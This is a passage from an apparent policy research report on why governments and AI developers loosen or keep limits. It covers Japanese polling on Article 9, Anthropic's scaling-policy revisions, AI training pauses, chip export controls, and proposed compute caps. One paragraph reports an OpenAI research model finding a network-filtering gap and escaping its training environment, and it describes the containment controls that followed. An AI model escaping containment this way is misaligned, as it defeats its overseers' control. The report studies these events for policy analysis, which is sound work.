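These studies also do not test whether a growing threat makes states abandon limits. Nelson collected data on conditions that might alarm a government, such as a rival's erratic leader, a recent change of leadership or new weapons technology, but left the full analysis for a later paper. Her data also describe the period of negotiation, while the fears that ended the ABM and INF treaties grew long after the treaties were signed.

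## Surveys and experiments on public support for restraint

Surveys let researchers ask people directly what they fear, which treaty datasets rarely record. Japan is the clearest test of whether public opinion can keep a limit in place, because no Japanese government can change the text of Article 9 without winning a referendum.

### Keeping Article 9 and strengthening the forces

The UTokyo-Asahi Survey, which Masaki Taniguchi of the University of Tokyo runs with the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, has questioned voters and politicians since 2003. For the early 2025 wave, the researchers mailed questionnaires to 3,000 randomly selected voters and received 1,899 valid replies. They printed the full text of Article 9 and asked whether it would be better to change it or leave it alone. The percentages below come from the counts in the Japanese codebook by 東京大学谷口研究室・朝日新聞社.

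| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be better to change Article 9 | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| Japan should strengthen its defences | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| Japan should keep its three non-nuclear principles | 69% | 8% | 22% |
| China is a threat to Japan, not a partner | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| The United States would really defend Japan in an emergency | 15% | 77% | 7% |

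At least 18 per cent of respondents must have wanted both stronger defences and an unchanged Article 9, because the two groups add up to 118 per cent of the sample. The true share is probably higher, since 18 per cent is the smallest possible overlap. By the same arithmetic, at least a third doubted that the United States would defend Japan and still wanted to keep the article. Japanese leaders loosened their interpretation of Article 9 partly because they feared abandonment, but that fear has not led most voters to support changing the text.

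Japanese governments have interpreted Article 9 so loosely that a voter can support it and also want a larger army and long-range missiles without contradiction. Support for the article is therefore weak evidence of support for the limits it once imposed.

Many Japanese voters evidently saw their country's military restraint weakening and supported the government anyway. In an *Asahi Shimbun* poll of 1,827 voters, published in April 2026, 84 per cent felt threatened by China's military power and 83 per cent thought the constitution's pacifist premise was being shaken. Among supporters of Sanae Takaichi's cabinet, 81 per cent thought the premise was being shaken, according to Financial News' *Japan Accelerates Toward a 'Country Able to Wage War'* (2026). A separate poll that month put her cabinet's approval at 69 per cent.

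One reason may be that few voters care much about the issue. In 2025 only 21 of 1,899 respondents, about 1 per cent, chose defending or amending the constitution as the issue they most wanted politicians to tackle. Sakaiya gives the same percentage for the wave of March and April 2026. This indifference makes an amendment harder to pass, but a government also risks few votes by reinterpreting the article.

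### How the wording changes the result

Support for a stronger military depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. The Star's *74% of Japanese want stronger defence* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,000 voters by the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* and the Japan Institute of International Affairs, which received 2,085 replies. *Cabinet Office Survey Shows Record High Support for Strengthening Japan’s Self-Defense Forces* describes a government survey of 3,000 adults in November and December 2025, which received 1,534 replies.

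| Survey | Main choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Yomiuri* and the institute, March 2026 | For or against stronger defence | 74% for, 24% against |
| UTokyo-Asahi, early 2025 | Five-point scale with a neutral middle | 62% for, 10% against |
| Cabinet Office, late 2025 | Strengthen the forces, keep them as they are, or reduce them | 45% strengthen, 50% keep, 2% reduce |

About half of the respondents to the Cabinet Office's survey were content with Japan's existing forces, a view they could not have expressed in answer to a simple for-or-against question. Only the Cabinet Office offered smaller forces as an option, and very few respondents chose it.

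Results on Article 9 vary too. In the news agency Jiji Press's annual poll in 2026, 42.2 per cent favoured amending the article and 38.6 per cent were against, according to Adnkronos' *TOKYO REPORT* (2026). In the previous poll, opponents led by 40.5 to 36.2 per cent. The paragraph of the article that restrains Japan's capabilities is much less popular than the one about war. In a 2025 poll described by Asia Economy, 80 per cent saw no need to revise the first paragraph, which renounces war, but respondents split 47 to 49 per cent on revising the second, which bans military forces.

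Waseda University professor Asaho Mizushima objects to polls that ask whether Japan should amend its constitution. In *権力者が改憲に前のめりの奇妙な風景* (2023), he compares the question to asking whether the country should change its civil code. Nobody can sensibly answer without knowing which article the pollster means, and each respondent may be thinking of a different one.

### Rising fear without rising support for amendment

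Japan's Cabinet Office has asked every three years or so since 1991 whether the country should strengthen the size and capabilities of the Self-Defense Forces. In late 2025, a record 45.2 per cent said yes. This was 3.7 percentage points more than in the previous survey, according to Jiji Press' *Record 45 pct in Japan Want SDF Enhancement* (2026), and experts linked the rise to Chinese pressure and wars elsewhere.

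Support for amending the constitution did not rise with it. The table combines results from Mizushima's column, the UTokyo-Asahi codebook, Asia Society's *The Spirit of the Japanese Constitution* and a blog post, *People Don’t Want Immediate Constitutional Amendment* (2026). Each cell gives the share in favour of amending the constitution in general, followed by the share against.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
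|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asahi Shimbun* | 56% for | 52% to 37% | 53% to 35% | 49% to 44% |
| *Yomiuri Shimbun* | – | 61% to 33% | – | 57% to 40% |

Opposition may have grown because an amendment had become a real possibility. Something similar happened under Shinzo Abe, when the public became more supportive of constitutional change in principle but opposed it under his leadership, according to *Constitutional change may be a matter of when, not if*. There is reason for caution, because support for amending Article 9 itself rose by six points in the Jiji Press poll. Still, a growing sense of threat has not produced the large majority that a government would want before risking a referendum.

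Security matters to people who already want to amend Japan's constitution. In a 2022 poll by the broadcaster NHK, 57 per cent of them said Japan had to respond to the changing security situation. Among those who opposed an amendment, 61 per cent wanted to protect Article 9. The same threat can therefore strengthen both camps, because some people want fewer limits on the military in a dangerous region and others fear that Japan will join a war.

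### Limits that voters cannot veto

Japan's government can abandon many of its other limits without a referendum, as the cabinet did in April 2026 when it dropped the ban on exporting lethal weapons. Public support for the ban was broad even after that decision. In a poll that June and July, reported in Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026), 53 per cent favoured keeping the ban or reconsidering the new policy, and another 36 per cent wanted to export only non-lethal equipment, even to allies.

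The non-nuclear principles may be a harder test. In the same poll, 76 per cent wanted to keep all three principles and 77 per cent opposed nuclear sharing with the United States, according to Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*. The government's idea of letting nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency would officially leave the principles in place, but voters who want to keep them may be left with only the wording.

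Voters also have few ways to punish a government for loosening such limits. The Council on Foreign Relations says almost no opposition party now challenges the government's aim of strengthening national security. A voter who supports the build-up but dislikes arms exports has no obvious party to vote for.

### A request for ships

In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Donald Trump asked Japan to help keep the Strait of Hormuz safe for shipping. The request concerned how Japan uses its forces rather than what it may build, but it tested whether the public would hold to an old limit under pressure from an ally. In a *Yomiuri Shimbun* telephone poll of 1,012 voters, 67 per cent opposed sending ships to the Middle East and 24 per cent were in favour. Prime Minister Takaichi reportedly cited Article 9 as a legal constraint at her summit with Trump (Financial News). Although she wants to amend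 the article, she found it useful for explaining why Japan might not help.

In polls by the newspaper *Nikkei*, opposition to sending forces fell from 74 per cent in March to 45 per cent in April, while support rose from 18 to 48 per cent. However, the April figure for support included 36 per cent who would send ships only after the war had ended and just 12 per cent who would send them while it continued. Most of the apparent change could have come from offering a safer option, such as clearing mines in peacetime, rather than from any new willingness to fight.

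Results from two polls a month apart may differ because the questions changed or because of events in between. An experiment can separate these effects by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. APARC's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* describes one that the Stanford Japan Barometer ran in the last wave of a panel survey around the February 2026 election. Without an added argument, respondents averaged 2.00 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose sending forces to Hormuz) to 4 (strongly support). Reminding people of Japan's dependence on imported energy raised support, though opposition persisted. Arguments about the alliance or the law made no clear difference.

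This experiment tested only one proposed deployment, but it suggests that people respond more to a danger to their own country than to an ally's needs. The cabinet also appealed to danger to Japan when it argued for collective self-defence in 2014. Many people may resist even that argument. In the *UTokyo ROLES Survey* of 2,146 people in March 2026 (Goroku, Iida and colleagues, 2026), 65 per cent were worried about Japan's security, yet more than 45 per cent rejected the use of force in any circumstances.

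### Usefulness and treaty commitments

Experiments in the United States suggest that public support for nuclear restraint weakens when nuclear weapons look more useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria that the president could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons, killing the same number of civilians either way. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack when both options were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed. The threat was the same in both versions, so the change came from the weapon's advantage. Finland's decision to drop its landmine ban but keep Åland demilitarised follows a similar logic.

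Commitments to disarmament can be more durable when the benefit of abandoning them is less concrete. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a survey of about 1,300 people in Japan, whose government has refused to join the treaty. About three-quarters of those who saw no arguments wanted Japan to join, and most respondents still did after reading arguments against it. But respondents gave up nothing by supporting the treaty in a survey, and the survey did not present them with a new attack or a rival caught cheating.

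### Limits on AI

Americans have told pollsters that they want both caution on AI and a lead in it, much as many Japanese want both Article 9 and a stronger military. For *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, surveyed about 3,100 adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

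The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked more directly about limiting a capability in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In its survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Some of them may have assumed that every country would stop.

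For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They asked whether respondents agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. Those who had first read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperating than with investing. Because both statements mentioned China, the results cannot show how much support for restraint falls when people are reminded of a rival.

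All three surveys are from 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced so much since then that their percentages are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026. A better test would keep the proposed limit the same and vary only the rival's behaviour. In an invented example, 60 per cent of 500 people support a compute cap that every major power has joined, and 50 per cent of another 500 support the same cap without China. China's absence has then lowered support by 10 points, give or take about 6. A third group could read that China has joined and that inspectors can check its data centres, which would show whether verification makes people more willing to accept the cap.

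Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would measure only people's first reaction to a few sentences. In a real crisis, they would hear competing arguments for weeks, and party leaders would tell their supporters which position to take. The experiment would therefore be a better guide to the direction of the effect in real politics than to its size. Surveys of voters are also weak evidence about officials, who have secret intelligence and will take the blame if a rival gets ahead.

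In the historical cases, voters had more influence on whether governments adopted limits than on whether they kept them. Popular support for disarmament helped push Warren Harding to call the Washington conference, but the naval treaty ended after a struggle among Japanese officers and politicians. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without needing anyone's approval, and Japan's parliament passed the 2015 security laws despite the largest street protests in decades. Voters have had the most power over the text of Article 9, but governments got around them by reinterpreting it. Public opinion can make it politically risky to abolish a limit openly, but it protects the limit much less when leaders can reinterpret it or drop it without a vote.

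## How existing limits on AI development have changed

AI developers and governments fear both their rivals, which is a reason to loosen limits, and the technology itself, which is a reason to tighten them. In November 2026, the head of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expressed both fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and in the next sentence argued that developers have to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

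In the worked game from the theory chapter, fear of the technology can offset fear that a rival will cheat. Suppose an actor loses 20 if its rival arms while it stays restrained. It will keep to a limit only if it puts the chance of cheating at 25 per cent or less. If it then decides that the technology is dangerous to build, so that the yearly value of arming alone falls from 4 to 2 and that of mutual arming from 1 to 0, the threshold rises to 39 per cent. This assumes that the danger comes from the actor's own work. If a rival's AI could cause the same catastrophe, staying restrained alone offers less protection, and the loss from doing so is larger. When that loss rises from 20 to 39, the threshold falls back to 25 per cent.

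Most limits on AI date from 2022 or later, and only a few companies and governments have set any, so there is too little evidence for firm conclusions. Companies also give their own explanations for changing their limits, and one that loosens a limit to save money has an incentive to blame its competitors instead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter protection against misuse and theft. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic added that other companies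 having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The table draws mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The July version was still current when Anthropic updated its website on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Makes safeguards less prescriptive and doubles the maximum time between tests to six months | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
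| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds, and drops a promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers lie elsewhere |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | One company cannot make the industry safe alone |
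| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, request outside reviews of risk reports | None given |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the danger more closely |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research, and guarantees fewer employees an unredacted risk report | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive |

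Before 2026, Anthropic mostly explained changes to its limits by citing what it had learned about testing. In 2024, for example, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then lengthened the interval to six months. The May 2025 change is harder to judge because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model.

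By then, under a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. But in the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model under development needed better security than the company had.

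Version 3.0 removed that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its new safety goals are public targets that it will grade itself on, not firm commitments.

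### Why Anthropic dropped it

In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

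In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

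These explanations are plausible, but Anthropic gave up the promise because of a threat it expected. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause and less careful rivals would not, "has not yet arisen".

The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that the promise was about to become harder to keep. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. The rewrite took effect two weeks later. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. This explanation is hard to separate from competition, because a pause hurts a company more when rivals are close behind.

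A weakness of the collective action argument is that every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic responds with conditional promises about "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match them, delaying development if necessary.

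Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic had this case in mind when it rewrote the policy, and Carlsmith's account of a developer that uses up its lead suggests why it is the hardest. The promises also depend on knowing how far competitors have got and how well they protect their models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. States that limit their weapons face the same difficulty, although some have inspectors to check what their rivals are doing.

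Anthropic's policy is also much easier to change than a treaty. The chief executive and a senior safety official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so others may get no advance notice. Japanese cabinets had to reinterpret Article 9 because they could not amend it, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its text, which at least left a clear record of the changes.

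### Similar exits at OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added a clause to its own framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

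The clause resembles the escalator clause in the second London naval treaty, which let members respond if an outside power built larger battleships. But the naval powers had to consult each other, and they settled on a new maximum size. OpenAI decides alone, and its safeguards only have to be stronger than a rival's, which may be a low standard if the rival is careless. The duty to announce any adjustment is more useful, since it would let other companies and governments respond.

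In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. Google thus cited international rivalry to justify work it had once ruled out, although the pledge had restricted only how its AI could be used and had never limited how powerful its models could be.

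### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, fear of the technology began to have more effect. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's framework. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the Hugging Face incident as an autonomous cyberattack.

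*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had nevertheless launched Astra by 11 September. The pause may have made the model safer, but it delayed its release by a few weeks at most. Siddiqui also reports that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. A joint pause would have eased the fear of falling behind.

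OpenAI paused again about a month after announcing the first pause. On 20 September, one of its research models found a gap in network filtering and escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI called that a long-term aim.

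In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, and its systems automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has got online. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). These rules govern how OpenAI trains its models but do little to limit how capable the models may become. The pauses limited capability, while the longer-lasting rules mainly made it safer to resume.

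Anthropic made the longest delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). No particular incident had caused the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei added that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably, and had limited its own employees' use of one model.

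Anthropic paused nine months after its February rewrite dropped an unconditional promise to do so. Supporters of the rewrite can cite this as evidence that a company does not need a binding rule to act carefully. But rivals can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a required one. Anthropic chose the start, the length and the conditions for ending it, and could have chosen differently if a competitor had released a stronger model that week.

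Anthropic's plans for using AI to build better AI show the same gap between principle and practice. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help create the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed for everyone, and roughly indicates how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise alone. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

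Safety may not have been the only motive for these pauses. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, a shortage that would have meant it gave up less by training more slowly. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before its announcement and faced public criticism from safety campaigners. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent afterwards, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage, although the rise may also have reflected rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking.

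### American controls on chips for China

Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. If the controls hold China back, American companies have more time to slow down without losing their lead, so the controls can make it easier for them to limit their own development.

The United States introduced its main controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, arguing that China was using the chips to modernise its armed forces. It tightened the controls for more than two years and then began to loosen them.

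| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the restrictions to chips that companies had redesigned to fall just outside them |
| December 2024 | Restricts sales of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Announces limits on chip sales to most of the world, then drops them in May before companies have to comply |
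| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy the earlier rules |
| July and August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows sales of the much stronger H200 case by case, with the government taking 25 per cent |

The 2022 US rule restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China legally. Navies had similarly built cruisers just under the Washington treaty's limit of 10,000 tons. But the United States could revise its rule within a year because it did not need China's agreement. That also made the rule easy to relax. The government allowed sales of the H200 only eight months after it had judged the H20 too powerful to sell freely, although the H200 has more than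 six times the H20's processing performance.

Fear of China helped to justify both the tightening and the loosening of American controls on chip exports. In 2022 American officials were worried mainly about what China's army and AI companies could do with American chips. Those who favoured sales in 2025 argued that a ban would push Chinese customers towards Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, and help it become a global competitor, while selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Lobbying by Nvidia and the government's share of the revenue may also have contributed to the loosening. It differs from the rearmament of West Germany because the United States still regarded China as a rival.

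Evasion also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone could verify. On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. The same day, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

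Huawei's substitutes have been weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system, but that system uses far more electricity than Nvidia's equivalent.

The United States had much more computing power than China when the loosening began. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in its database of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 per cent. The database covered only a fraction of the world's systems, and Chinese companies had become more secretive about theirs. The controls probably account for some of the gap, since they limit the chips China can buy and the tools it can use to make its own.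 American companies were also spending much more on data centres, so the size of the gap does not show how much effect the controls had.

### Legal duties in California and the European Union

Laws now set some requirements for frameworks that were once purely voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any important change within 30 days of making it, with a justification. In 2026 OpenAI issued a document matching its practices to California's law and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under California's law, a developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to give a reason, much as a state does when it uses a supreme-interests clause to leave a treaty. Unlike the state, the developer can give its reason after the change takes effect.

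The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer may still train a model above this threshold, but it has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

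The EU kept to that date but postponed most of its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. These rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It was also trying to reduce the regulatory burden on European businesses, so concern about competitiveness probably played a part. But the postponed rules mainly limit how organisations use AI, and the EU did not postpone the Commission's powers over the most capable models, where international competition is fiercest.

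The gaps in those powers matter more than the timetable. The Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's model escaped during research, and Anthropic's delay concerned a model it had not yet trained. The Act gives the Commission much more control over what companies sell in Europe than over what they build elsewhere.

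## Proposals for international limits on AI development

No international agreement yet caps how powerful an AI model its members may build. The most detailed draft of one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. They think developers are not on track to control artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and that it could plausibly cause human extinction. Their agreement would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until someone can build it safely.

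### Caps on computation, chips and research

The United States and China would lead the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that could act only by consensus, and they would oversee a technical body that coordinated inspections. The main limit would be on the number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
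| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exemptions |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Under the proposal, companies could keep running those models but not change them much.

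To enforce the cap, governments would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

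The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chip designs and on ways of training a model across many undeclared sites. Each government would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview them.

The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave under a supreme-interests clause with twelve months' notice, but would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still use sabotage or military force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

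### Deciding when to lift a cap

Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a field of safety research with years of success behind it, but leave the details open. Finke studies that question for a simpler agreement, a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: does the condition capture whether the risks have really fallen?
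- Verifiability: can all the members tell whether someone has met it?
- Sovereignty: does it leave each state a plausible way out?
- Precedent: have similar conditions worked in earlier agreements?

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
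|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | – | High | – | Medium |

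Only progress in preparedness (both safety research and society's ability to cope) rates high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure it. A panel of experts could vote, or well-paid testers could try to break a model's safeguards, but Finke does not think any single test is sufficient.

Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Finke adapts this from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to research the problem and left binding limits to a later protocol. His agreement would instead impose the limit immediately and leave the conditions for relaxing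 it until later.

The five-year term has the same weakness as New START's. Members would have to agree to keep the cap, so a member that expected to win a race could let it lapse by refusing. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed limit to expire can use the time to prepare to expand. It would be safer to keep the cap in force until members agreed on conditions, although some governments might then refuse to sign.

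### How much a fixed cap permits

A compute cap would push competition towards better training methods, much as the Washington treaty pushed navies towards cruisers. If training methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years developers under a fixed cap could train models that would have taken gᵗ times as much computation at the start. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that g is about 3.

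| Years under the cap | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27 | 125 |
| 5 (Finke's term) | 7.6 | 243 | 3,125 |
| 7 (with his extension) | 17 | 2,187 | 78,125 |

After three years with g at 3, a model trained at the cap would match one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start, well above the EU's threshold. The lower threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, a hundredth of the cap, would fail too. Because 3 to the power 4.2 is about 100, in a little over four years anyone could match the largest model the agreement first allowed, without approval, by running 16 H100s for about a week.

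The estimate of 3 is an average and may be too low for late 2026. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI able to automate AI research would speed up these improvements. They want to restrict research to reduce g, and even a half-effective ban would help a great deal. The technical body they propose could also lower the cap immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

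Finke's simpler agreement has no research ban, and he accepts that models would keep improving under it. He expects members to raise the cap in steps as they become better prepared. But if g is 3, members would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capabilities steady.

Competition could also shift from training new models to using existing ones more. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. Six months later, Anthropic found it hard to be sure that its newest model could not. If models already in use can do such research, inspectors have to know what work those models are doing, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

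### Countries outside the agreement

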